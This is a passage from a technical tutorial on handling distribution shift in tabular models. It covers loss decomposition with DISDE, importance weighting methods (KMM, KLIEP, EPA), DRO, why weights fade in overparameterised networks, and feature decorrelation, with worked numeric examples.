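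This calculation requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the rows with a predicted probability of 0.3 should be test rows. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the rows. Small errors in probabilities near 1 change the ratio a lot. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.98 gives a ratio of 49, while 0.99 gives a ratio of 99. A quick first check is whether the average predicted probability equals α.

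Under pure covariate shift, the training loss weighted by the density ratio equals the test loss, so a modeller can estimate the test loss without test labels. This is useful where outcomes arrive late, as with loan defaults. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, propose doing this without estimating the full ratio, which they consider notoriously difficult. Their method keeps the weights on the training rows as close to equal as possible while matching chosen statistics of the weighted rows to those of the test rows.

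Weighted training rows can match the test rows on some statistics and still give a poor estimate of the test error. If half the weighted training rows have a value of −1 and half a value of 1, their mean is the same as that of test rows split evenly between −2 and 2, but a model can behave very differently on the two sets. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each feature, and the model's own predictions, into ten bins and match the share of rows in each bin. They report that their estimates of the test error were 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. Like weighting by the density ratio, this approach assumes that one model could do well on both distributions. If P(Y|X) has changed too much, reweighting the old rows cannot reveal the new error rate.

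### Splitting the loss with DISDE

With labelled test rows, a modeller can measure the loss directly and investigate where it comes from. Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky developed a method for this, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on rows with features x when the outcome follows the training relation P(Y|X), and R_Q(x) the same average when it follows the test relation Q(Y|X). The difference R_Q(x) − R_P(x) is the change in average loss due to concept shift at x. It is defined only for values of x that occur in both distributions.

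DISDE therefore compares the two relations on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to rows that are common in both samples:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If either density is zero, so is s(x). If the two distributions are the same, S is the same as both. Writing E_P, E_Q and E_S for averages over the features in each distribution, the change in loss splits into

L_Q(f) − L_P(f) = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

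The difference E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] is a covariate-shift term. It can be called the harder-rows term because it is large if the rows that both samples share were already harder for the model than the average training row. E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] is the concept-shift term, because the features stay the same and only the relation between features and label changes. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] is another covariate-shift term. It can be called the new-rows term because it is large if the model does badly on rows that are common in the test data but rare or absent in training.

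An invented example with three age groups shows the calculation. Loss here is the share of wrong predictions.

| Age | Training rows | Test rows | Shared distribution | Error, training relation | Error, test relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 to 59 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 0% | 30% | 0% | unknown | 40% |

The value of pq/(p + q) is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2 for people under 30, 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2 for those aged 30 to 59, and zero for the oldest group. Rescaled to sum to one, these values give shares of 50%, 50% and 0%.

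The average error is 14% on the training data. On the shared distribution, it is 15% with the training relation and 20% with the test relation. On the test data, it is 27%. Of the 13 percentage point rise, 1 point comes from harder rows, 5 from concept shift and 7 from new rows.

Rows in real tables rarely fall into a few distinct groups, so DISDE uses the domain classifier to weight each row individually. If r(x) is the estimated density ratio, each training row gets a weight of r/(1 + r) and each test row 1/(1 + r). In the example, r is 0.5 for people under 30, so their training rows get a weight of 1/3 and their test rows 2/3. People over 60 have no training rows, so their test rows get a weight of zero. The weighted average loss on the training rows estimates E_S[R_P], and the weighted average loss on the test rows estimates E_S[R_Q].

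These weights lie between 0 and 1, whereas the density ratio has no upper limit. The estimates must use rows the model was not trained on, because overfitting would otherwise look like a shift. Repeating the whole procedure on resampled rows (the bootstrap) gives a standard error for each term.

### Predicting employment from census data

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* tests the method on shifts with known causes. In each case, a random forest uses 2018 US census data to predict whether a person has a job, and a second random forest is the domain classifier.

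In the first case, the researchers removed education from the features, trained the model on people in West Virginia and applied it to people in Maryland, who tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Education affects employment, so leaving it out causes concept shift.

The other cases involve selection by age. One model was trained only on people aged 25 or younger, most of whom are still in school and easy to predict. Another was trained on data that overrepresented this age group. Both then made predictions for the general population.

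| Training data | Harder rows | Concept shift | New rows | Remedy | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61%, 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more people of all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training rows | 69%, 80% |

The three terms are in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors below one point. DISDE assigned most of the loss to the correct kind of shift each time. In the case with only young people, the domain classifier also relied most on age, which pointed to the group missing from the training data.

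The numbers are a less clear guide to whether to reweight or collect data. When young people were merely overrepresented, the new-rows term was still more than twice as large as the harder-rows term, even though reweighting was enough. The new-rows term covers both rare and absent rows, and reweighting can help only with the rare ones. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* calls the division between the two covariate-shift terms somewhat arbitrary. Before paying for new data, a modeller should therefore count how many training rows resemble the ones the model gets wrong.

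The method also works on embeddings instead of raw features. The researchers used this to find out why a neural network called DANN failed to improve the classification of satellite images. DANN learns embeddings that look alike in the training and test data, and it reduced the two covariate-shift terms from 2.8 to 0.3 points and from 4.6 to 1.5 points. But making the embeddings look alike also changed the relationship between the embeddings and the outcome. The concept-shift term rose from about zero to 5.3 points, which cancelled nearly all of the gain. Nothing in this mechanism is specific to images, so it could also occur with tabular data.

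### Where the decomposition can mislead

The harder-rows term can be calculated without test labels, because it uses the training outcomes and the features of both samples. The other two terms need enough test labels to estimate an average loss, but fewer than training a new model would require.

DISDE cannot separate concept shift from unfamiliar features in rows outside the overlap. In the invented example, the 40% error for people over 60 may arise because the model never learned about them or because age affects the outcome differently in the new population, but DISDE counts all of it in the new-rows term. When there is very little overlap, the shared distribution also depends on a handful of rows, and the concept-shift term describes only those rows.

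Errors in the domain classifier affect all three terms, so its probabilities need to be calibrated here too. Column averages provide a further check, since the weighted training rows and the weighted test rows should have about the same average in every column if the weights are right. The exact definition of the shared distribution matters less. When the researchers replaced it with one proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), their conclusions hardly changed.

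P(Y|X) can change even when the concept-shift term is small or negative. In the fever example, a virus lowers the risk of sepsis for feverish patients from 14% to 9%. A model that still predicts 14% is now wrong, but its average squared error for these patients falls from 0.121 to 0.086, because an outcome with a 9% chance is easier to predict. The concept-shift term is therefore negative, even though retraining would improve the model. Changes that raise the loss for some people and lower it for others can also cancel out, leaving the term small.

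The covariate-shift terms also include changes in difficulty, which reweighting cannot undo. The relative regret from the previous section can reveal these changes, but it requires more labels.

The method compares only two distributions at a time. It also requires a loss that is an average over rows, so it does not apply directly to the F1 score or to the loss of the worst-off group. The open-source package WhyShift implements the method for tables, and *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* used it to analyse its own datasets.

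### Choosing a remedy

Each term suggests a different place to look first:

| Largest term | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Harder rows | The test data contain more of the cases that the model already found difficult | Reweight the training rows; if the model already fits these cases well, look for a more informative column |
| Concept shift | A missing variable, a change in measurement or a change in behaviour | Check how both sources record each column, add the missing variable, or label new rows and retrain |
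| New rows | Cases that were rare or absent in training | Reweight if there are enough similar training rows; otherwise collect and label such cases |

If the total loss is small, the model may not need changing, even if many columns have shifted. But a small average loss can hide a large loss in one group. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Their method, SHIFT, looks for such groups. The modeller decides in advance how large a group and how large a loss must be to matter, which avoids flagging trivial shifts. SHIFT then tests whether covariate or concept shift causes a loss of that size in any group, and which columns could explain it.

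Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. The model came from an academic hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% at a hospital that serves poorer patients. In one group, which made up 41.8% of the patients there, covariate shift lowered accuracy by 15.4%. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both covariate and concept shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group, so that part of the problem needed no reweighting or retraining.

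SHIFT flags every column that its tests fail to rule out, so a flagged column is only a candidate. The tests rule out fewer columns when samples are small. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) offers an alternative, SGShift, which searches for a small set of features that can account for a concept shift. The paper reports that SGShift needs few rows from the new population.

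Knowing who is affected can also limit the harm that updating a model does to some people's predictions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict public health insurance coverage, and its accuracy fell by 13.7% in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC there from 0.69 to 0.73 but made predictions worse for some people. Updating it only for the affected group, using the demographic columns that SHIFT had flagged, gave an AUC of 0.75. The confidence intervals of the two updated models overlap, so the difference in overall AUC may be due to chance. In the group that full retraining had harmed most, the AUC was 0.66 with the targeted update and 0.42 with full retraining, but these intervals were wide and also overlapped.

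## Reweighting the training rows

Importance weighting multiplies the loss of each training row by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the test density to the training density, so rows that are more common in the test data than in the training data count for more during training. XGBoost and many other tabular models accept a weight for each row. Finding good weights and judging whether they will help is harder.

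### Why the weighted training loss equals the test loss

Let R(x) be the average loss of a model f on rows with features x. The expected test loss is the average of R(x) over the test distribution of the features:

L_Q(f) = Σ q(x) R(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

L_Q(f) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · R(x)

This is an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the density ratio. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation for continuous features, using integrals, in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. The derivation requires covariate shift, because R(x) would otherwise differ between the training and test data. It also requires overlap, because it divides by p(x).

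Writing w(x) for the density ratio, the modeller can therefore minimise

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

which estimates the test loss but uses outcomes only from the training rows.

### An example with two age groups

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 training rows describe young people and 200 describe old people, and that the shares are reversed in the test data. Each young row gets a weight of 20%/80%, or 0.25, and each old row a weight of 80%/20%, or 4. If a model is wrong for 10% of the young and 30% of the old, its unweighted error is 14%. Its weighted error is

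(800 × 0.25 × 10% + 200 × 4 × 30%) / 1,000 = 26%

This is the correct test error, since 20% of 10% plus 80% of 30% is also 26%.

The estimate is less precise than an unweighted one, because 80% of the weight now falls on 200 rows. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The weighted rows are about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones. The standard error of the estimated error rate rises from 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

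Weighting can also change which model looks best. Suppose a second model is wrong for 14% of the young and 20% of the old. Its error is 15.2% in ordinary cross-validation, which is higher than the first model's, but 18.8% with the weights, which is clearly lower than the first model's. Importance weights are useful in cross-validation even if the modeller trains every candidate without them. But Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which weighted estimates of the error were consistently too low. This can happen when most samples miss the rare rows that would have had the largest weights.

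Weights change the fitted model when it has to compromise between groups of rows. In the parabola example, 10% of the training rows and all of the test rows came from [1,2]. The density ratio is 0 on [0,1] and 10 on [1,2], so with enough rows the weighted fit is the best line for [1,2]. Its error there is 0.0056, compared with 0.29 for the unweighted line, but it uses only a tenth of the training rows.

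### When a few rows carry most of the weight

The weights average 1 over the training distribution, so for a large sample the effective sample size is roughly n/E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight. The effective sample size shrinks as the weights vary more. In the age example, E[w²] is 3.25, which again gives 308. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, derives limits on the error of a weighted model that also depend on E[w²].

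E[w²] can be infinite even if the two distributions overlap everywhere. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a feature normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in the test data. Few training rows lie far from zero, and those few get very large weights. In a sample of 1,000, the most extreme row typically has about 930 times the weight of a row at the centre. For normal distributions, E[w²] is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the test standard deviation.

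Cortes and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a classifier had to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. When the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the test data, the weighted classifier misclassified nearly half the test points, even with 5,000 training points. When the training data had 0.75 times the spread, the error fell quickly as the sample grew. The experiment used the true density ratio for the weights, so better estimates would not have helped.

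The number of columns matters too, because shifts that are modest in each column multiply. If a normally distributed column keeps its variance and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, E[w²] is exp(δ²). For d independent columns of this kind, it is exp(dδ²). The table shows what remains of 100,000 training rows when every column moves by half a standard deviation:

| Columns that shift | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
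|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 77,900 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 28,700 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8,200 |
| 20 | 148 | 670 |
| 40 | 22,000 | 5 |

Correlated columns can make this better or worse. An effective sample size calculated from the actual weights may be too high, because the rows that would have the largest weights are often missing from the sample.

Some of this loss is avoidable. If the model does not use a column, and the column adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other columns provide, the modeller can leave it out when calculating the weights. Including it would reduce precision without correcting any error.

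### Clipping and flattening the weights

Making the weights more equal reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces bias. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives ordinary training and λ = 1 gives the full density ratio. Relative weighting uses

q(x) / [(1 − λ) p(x) + λ q(x)]

which can never exceed 1/λ. Applied to the age example, where the correct answer is 26%, they give the following results. Each estimate divides by the sum of the weights.

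| Weights | Young | Old | Estimated test error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 14% | 1,000 |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.08 | 24.8% | 354 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 23.3% | 424 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 640 |
| Density ratio | 0.25 | 4 | 26% | 308 |

The full density ratio is probably the best choice here, because flattening the weights reduces the standard error by about one percentage point but adds six points of bias. With 20 training rows instead of 1,000, the full weights would give a standard error of about 18 points, and flattening would be more attractive.

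Researchers disagree somewhat about how much clipping helps, though their positions are compatible. Cortes and colleagues warn that it may not always improve a model. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove that it can speed up learning if the limit suits the problem. A modeller without test labels has little information for choosing that limit. Cross-validation with the unclipped weights can compare several limits, but it is imprecise when a few rows carry most of the weight.

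### Getting weights from unlabelled test rows

If a survey selected each row with a known probability, the modeller can weight the row by the inverse of that probability. Otherwise, the modeller has to estimate the weights by comparing training and test features. Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and then dividing q(x) by p(x) works badly with many columns, and a small error in a small p(x) can produce a huge weight. The domain classifier described earlier and several other methods estimate the ratio directly instead.

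Kernel mean matching (KMM) picks weights that make the training rows look like the test rows on average. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, represent each row x by a vector Φ(x) and choose the weights βᵢ that minimise

‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where the xᵢ are the n training rows and the x′ⱼ are the m test rows. Each weight must lie between zero and a limit B, and the average weight must be close to 1. If Φ(x) is just the row itself, this matches only the column means. A Gaussian kernel, which measures how close two rows are, corresponds to a much richer Φ. With such a kernel and unlimited data, the solution is exactly the density ratio. In practice, a training row gets a large weight if it is close to many test rows and has few training rows near it to share the weight.

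Huang and colleagues tested KMM by fitting a straight line to data from the curve y = x³ − x plus noise. In the training data, x had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the best line has a slope of 0.5. In the test data, x had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best line has a slope of −0.73. The unweighted line therefore predicted the test data very poorly. Over 100 trials, KMM did better than weighting by the true density ratio. A likely reason is that its weights also correct for chance differences between the training and test samples.

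They then created biased training sets from real tables and other benchmark data. KMM improved on unweighted training in all 23 experiments, and in 13 it was the most accurate method, ahead of weighting by the true selection probabilities. These conditions were favourable because the researchers produced the shifts by selecting rows from a single dataset.

KMM has a tuning problem, however. The width of the kernel affects the weights, but KMM calculates weights only for the rows it has seen, so the modeller cannot check them on held-out rows. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, solves this by estimating a function ŵ(x) that gives a weight to any row. The function is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on test rows, each with a height of zero or more.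 KLIEP chooses the heights that maximise

Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ)

over the test rows, while keeping the average of ŵ(xᵢ) over the training rows at 1. This is equivalent to making the reweighted training distribution as close as possible to the test distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The modeller can choose the width of the bumps by computing the same sum on test rows held out from the fit, which requires no outcomes.

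Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA), the method of Amoukou and colleagues for estimating test error, calculates a weight for each training row as

wᵢ ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ))

where Φ(xᵢ) records the bins, described earlier, into which the row's features and prediction fall. The vector ξ has one number per bin, so a row's weight is a product of one factor for its age, one for its income, and so on. Finding ξ is a small convex problem whose size depends on the number of bins, while the problem that KMM solves grows with the number of training rows. In tests on a laptop, EPA took 4.6 seconds on average, KMM 238 seconds and a domain classifier 2.4 seconds.

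The product form limits what EPA can correct. If the correlation between two features reverses but each feature keeps the same distribution, the feature bins already match. EPA then leaves the weights equal unless the distribution of the model's predictions has changed.

With a single column of two values, KMM, KLIEP and EPA give the same weights. In the age example, each can reproduce the test shares with weights of 0.25 and 4. Their weights differ when there are too many combinations of values to match them all.

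### Weighting without test data

A modeller who has no test rows cannot estimate a density ratio. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution within a set distance ρ of the training distribution:

minimise over f: max { E_Q[L(Y, f(X))] : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

On a finite table, each candidate Q is a set of weights on the training rows. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats DRO as reweighting with weights that change during training. The algorithm gives more weight to rows with a high loss, updates the model, and repeats.

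The distance measure D determines which weights are allowed. Chi-squared DRO limits the variance of the weights, the average of (w − 1)², to ρ, so the effective sample size cannot fall below n/(1 + ρ). DRO based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the largest weight to 1/α, so the worst case is the average loss over the fraction α of rows with the highest losses.

These worst cases can be far worse than the shift that actually occurs. In the age example, the weights are 0.25 and 4, with a variance of 2.25. The tightest limits that include this shift are therefore ρ = 2.25 for chi-squared and α = 25% for CVaR. The model is wrong on 140 of the 1,000 training rows. With α at 25%, CVaR averages over 250 rows that include all 140 errors, which gives an error of 56%. The chi-squared limit allows an error of 66%. The true test error is only 26%, because the real shift changes the mix of ages,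 while DRO can move weight to the misclassified rows at any age.

This caution gives some protection against concept shift because the weights can favour rows with particular outcomes as well as particular features. However, a model trained to allow for an error of 66% may be less accurate on ordinary rows, and rows with wrongly recorded outcomes get a lot of weight because the model keeps getting them wrong.

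Group DRO makes the set of distributions smaller by moving weight only between groups that the modeller names in advance, such as hospitals or age bands. It minimises the loss of the worst-off group. After each step, the total weight gₖ of group k changes according to

gₖ ∝ gₖ exp(ν Rₖ)

where Rₖ is the group's current average loss and ν sets the speed. If the two age groups start with half the weight each and ν is 1, errors of 10% and 30% raise the share of the old to 55%. Their share keeps rising for as long as their loss is higher. If old people are simply harder to predict, nearly all the weight can end up on them, even when the model already predicts them as well as it can.

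Balancing is simpler and keeps the weights fixed. Each row in group k gets a weight proportional to 1/nₖ, where nₖ is the group's size, so every group has the same total weight. In the age example, this gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5 and an effective sample size of 640. Balancing treats the test data as half young and half old, which is closer to the true mix than the original 80% and 20%.

Modellers often balance outcome classes in the same way, but this distorts predicted probabilities. In the fever example, 2% of patients have sepsis, so balancing gives each septic patient a weight of 25 and each of the others a weight of 0.51. The predicted risk for a feverish patient rises from 14% to 89%, which would be correct only if half the test patients had sepsis. Otherwise the modeller has to convert the probabilities back using Bayes' rule.

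### Missing rows and changed outcomes

Weights cannot replace rows that are absent from the training data. In the previous section's example with three age groups, 30% of the people in the test data are 60 or over, but the training data contain none. The correct weights are 0.5 for people under 30 and 1 for those aged 30 to 59. Their average over the training rows is 0.7, which is the share of the test distribution that the training data cover. Many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the missing 30%. The weighted error is then 15.7%, while the true test error is 27%.

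EPA can return weights in such cases too. If no weighting of the training rows reproduces the test averages, EPA picks the weights that come closest. A modeller should therefore check how well the weighted training rows match the test rows, and look separately for test rows that are unlike anything in the training data.

Part of the underestimate in the example comes from concept shift, because the error for people aged 30 to 59 rose from 20% to 30%. Density ratios calculated from features contain no information about such changes. In the fever example, feverish patients get the same weight under all three kinds of shift, so the weighted model predicts the same risk for them in each case. That prediction is right only under covariate shift.

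### Networks that fit every training row

Importance weights can also lose their effect during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a neural network to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer had a clear relation to the weights. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average, while models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. Changing the weights therefore made no more difference than changing the random starting point.

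A network with enough parameters can predict every training outcome exactly, so it doesn't have to trade error on one row against error on another. Each row's loss is then zero, and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero. Many parameter settings achieve this, and the weights could still affect which one training reaches, but in linear models they don't.

Suppose a model predicts θ₁ + 2θ₂ for its only training row, whose outcome is 5. Gradient descent (which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) changes θ₁ and θ₂ in the proportion 1:2. Starting from zero, it ends at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2. Giving the row a larger weight makes each step longer but doesn't change the endpoint. With several rows, different weights give different paths, but Zhai and colleagues prove that the endpoint is the same. Their proof assumes a squared loss, a training error that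 reaches zero, and rows whose feature vectors are linearly independent.

Classifiers that use the logistic loss behave differently, because this loss never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. In a linear classifier, the decision boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest rows on either side. The rows' weights have no effect on that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides a theoretical account of how the effect of the weights fades in deep networks.

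Zhai and colleagues extend the result from fixed weights to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO. For regression, they also extend it from linear models to very wide neural networks. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same linear model.

Regularisation with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, can make the row weights matter again by stopping the model from fitting every row exactly. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalisation also seemed to help, for reasons they could not fully explain. They object that the strength of the L2 penalty then controls how much the weights count, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

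Zhai and colleagues show that a weak penalty is not enough, because a regularised network that still fits the training data almost perfectly makes predictions close to those of an ordinary network. In the demonstration with six digits, a penalty of 0.1 made no lasting difference. A penalty of 10 produced three different models, but they no longer fitted the training data exactly.

Early stopping ends training before the effect of the weights has faded. Practitioners may already stop that early. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with a language model, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while practitioners usually train that model for three or four. Zhai and colleagues say that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but that larger comparisons on real shifts still found no significant gain over ordinary training.

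Other methods change the training data or the loss function, not just the weights. When Byrd and Lipton removed rows from one class instead of giving them a lower weight, the predictions did change. This works because the removed rows no longer constrain the model, but it also discards data. Zhai and colleagues suggest loss functions that require a larger margin for small groups, or that decline more slowly for rows the model already classifies correctly.

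None of these experiments used tabular data. The mechanism should also apply to a network trained until it fits every row of a table, but many tabular models don't fit their training data nearly that closely. Boosted trees with a limited depth and number of rounds usually can't fit every row exactly, so weights can affect which rows they fit best. In a tree grown until each leaf contains a single row, the weights could influence only the choice of splits. Weighting may therefore do little when the training loss is close to zero.

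### When ordinary training is enough

Shimodaira showed that a correctly specified parametric model needs no weights under covariate shift. Gogolashvili and colleagues show the same for kernel ridge regression, a method that includes both simple linear models and very flexible ones. If a kernel ridge regression model cannot represent the true relation exactly, it needs importance weighting to approach the best fit for the test distribution as the sample grows.

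More flexible models generally have less to gain from reweighting, but they can still be misspecified, for example if they assume a smooth relation but the risk jumps at a legal age limit. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) report in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* that KMM helped most when the model was simpler than the data would suggest. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that making the model more complex is not a complete solution, because an overly complex model has high variance. Choosing the right complexity requires cross-validation, which has to use weights under covariate shift.

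Amoukou and colleagues tested this with XGBoost on 292 covariate shifts, which they created by splitting three tables according to the values of one feature at a time. They kept 10% of the rows from the target side in the source data, so there was always some overlap. Each method then added new trees to an existing model, using a separate set of source rows. The table shows the average relative improvement on target data for shifts that had harmed the original model:

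| Rows used to update the model | Error had risen by up to 0.106 | Error had risen by 0.106 to 0.211 |
|---|---|---|
| Source rows, equal weights | 9.3% | 24.2% |
| Source rows, domain classifier weights | 8.5% | 24.7% |
| Source rows, KMM weights | 9.8% | 23.6% |
| Source rows, EPA weights | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| Labelled target rows, equal weights | 11.9% | 26.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training on additional rows. The best weights added at most 1.4 percentage points, and some weights gave worse results than no weighting. The KMM figures may understate the method's performance, because this version matched only the column means.

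For a linear model that could not represent the true relation, however, updating with equal weights brought almost no gain on harmful shifts and sometimes made the model worse, while all the weighting methods improved it substantially. EPA was the most consistent. When the researchers changed the share of each outcome as well as the features, EPA improved XGBoost by 6% to 18%, depending on the severity of the shift. Using labelled target rows improved it by 37% to 50%.

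Flexible models can sometimes gain more than this, as the random forest trained on too many young people did in the employment example from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Limits on tree depth or leaf size can force a forest to trade accuracy on one age group for accuracy on another, which may explain the gain, though the experiment does not establish this.

A simple way to check whether the weights matter is to train the model with and without them and compare the predictions on unlabelled test rows. If the predictions are nearly the same, the weights can make little difference to the test error. If they differ a lot, labelling a few of the rows where the models disagree most will help show which model is better on those rows.

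## Removing correlation between features or embeddings

Decorrelation removes correlations between features during training so that the model cannot use one feature as a stand-in for another. Unlike importance weighting, it needs no information about the test data.

### Why a model relies on a feature with no effect

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe patients, who stay for 0, 1 and 4 extra days. If severity S takes the values 0, 1 and 2, the extra stay is S². Doctors order a scan (V = 1) for 10% of the mild and moderate patients and for 90% of the severe ones. The scan has no effect on the stay, yet the best linear model is

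1.72 S + 0.71 V − 0.31

A straight line in S can't fit the curve. Most scanned patients are severe cases, so raising the prediction for scanned patients improves the fit, and the scan gets a positive coefficient.

A second hospital scans 90% of its mild and moderate patients but only 10% of its severe ones. The stay depends on severity exactly as before, so this is pure covariate shift. The table compares the model above with the best linear model for training data in which scans are independent of severity:

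| Model | Mean squared error, first hospital | Mean squared error, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.72 S + 0.71 V − 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 2 S − 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The second model is slightly less accurate in the first hospital but avoids a large loss of accuracy in the second. A model with a column for S² would avoid this trade-off, because it would predict the stay exactly without using the scan, at any level of correlation. Like importance weighting, decorrelation mainly helps misspecified models.

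*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much correlation between features can increase the error in linear regression slopes. It models the outcome as a linear function of the features plus noise and a bias b(x), which can take any form but never exceeds δ. Even with unlimited rows, the vector of fitted slopes can be wrong by as much as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, that eigenvalue is 1 − |ρ|. The error can therefore reach δ without correlation, 1.6δ at a correlation of 0.6 and 10δ at 0.99.

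### Penalising correlated embeddings

A neural network can change its own embeddings, so one way to decorrelate them is to add a penalty to the training loss:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ Σ Cⱼₖ²

Here Cⱼₖ is the covariance of embedding dimensions j and k over the training rows, the second sum runs over all pairs of different dimensions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The network can satisfy this penalty without becoming more robust. If S and V have the same variance, then S + V and S − V have zero covariance, however strongly S and V are correlated. A final linear layer can still recover V from this sum and difference, so the model can rely on V as much as before.

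The network can also reduce the covariance penalty by discarding information, because a dimension with the same value for every row has zero covariance with all the others. The prediction loss limits this, but with a large λ the network may still discard a dimension that helps to predict the outcome.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses a more selective penalty for image classifiers. A second network learns to predict each embedding dimension from the others. The classifier trains with a penalty on the correlation between these predictions and the remaining dimensions, so the penalty applies to the predictable part of each dimension. Training alternates between the two networks, and the second is not needed afterwards. Guo and colleagues prefer this to row weights partly because row weights need one extra parameter per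 training row.

A penalty may also interfere with learning. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender system that represents each user by several embeddings, one per interest. Early in training, the dependence between these embeddings rose along with validation accuracy. After about 20,000 steps, accuracy stopped improving while dependence kept rising slowly. Liu and colleagues argue that penalising dependence directly could make training unstable and slow, so they used row weights instead. These results fit their argument, but don't show that the late rise in dependence caused accuracy to stall.

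### Weights that make features independent

Row weights leave the features alone and change how much each row counts. A simplified version of the scan example has 100 patients, who are either mild or severe:

| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, scan | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Severe, no scan | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Mild, scan | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Mild, no scan | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |

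Weighting reduces the correlation between severity and scans from 0.6 to zero. Among scanned patients, the share of severe cases falls from 80% to 50%, the same as among unscanned patients, so a scan no longer helps predict severity. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 64.

Shen and colleagues' method, the sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO), finds such weights with a classifier. It makes a second table by drawing each column's values at random, independently of the other columns, which keeps each column's distribution but removes the relations between columns. It then trains a classifier to tell the new table from the original. The classifier's odds give the density ratio, as a domain classifier's odds do for training and test rows. In the example, the new table has about 25 patients in each cell, so the weights are 25/40 = 0.625 and 25/10 = 2.5.

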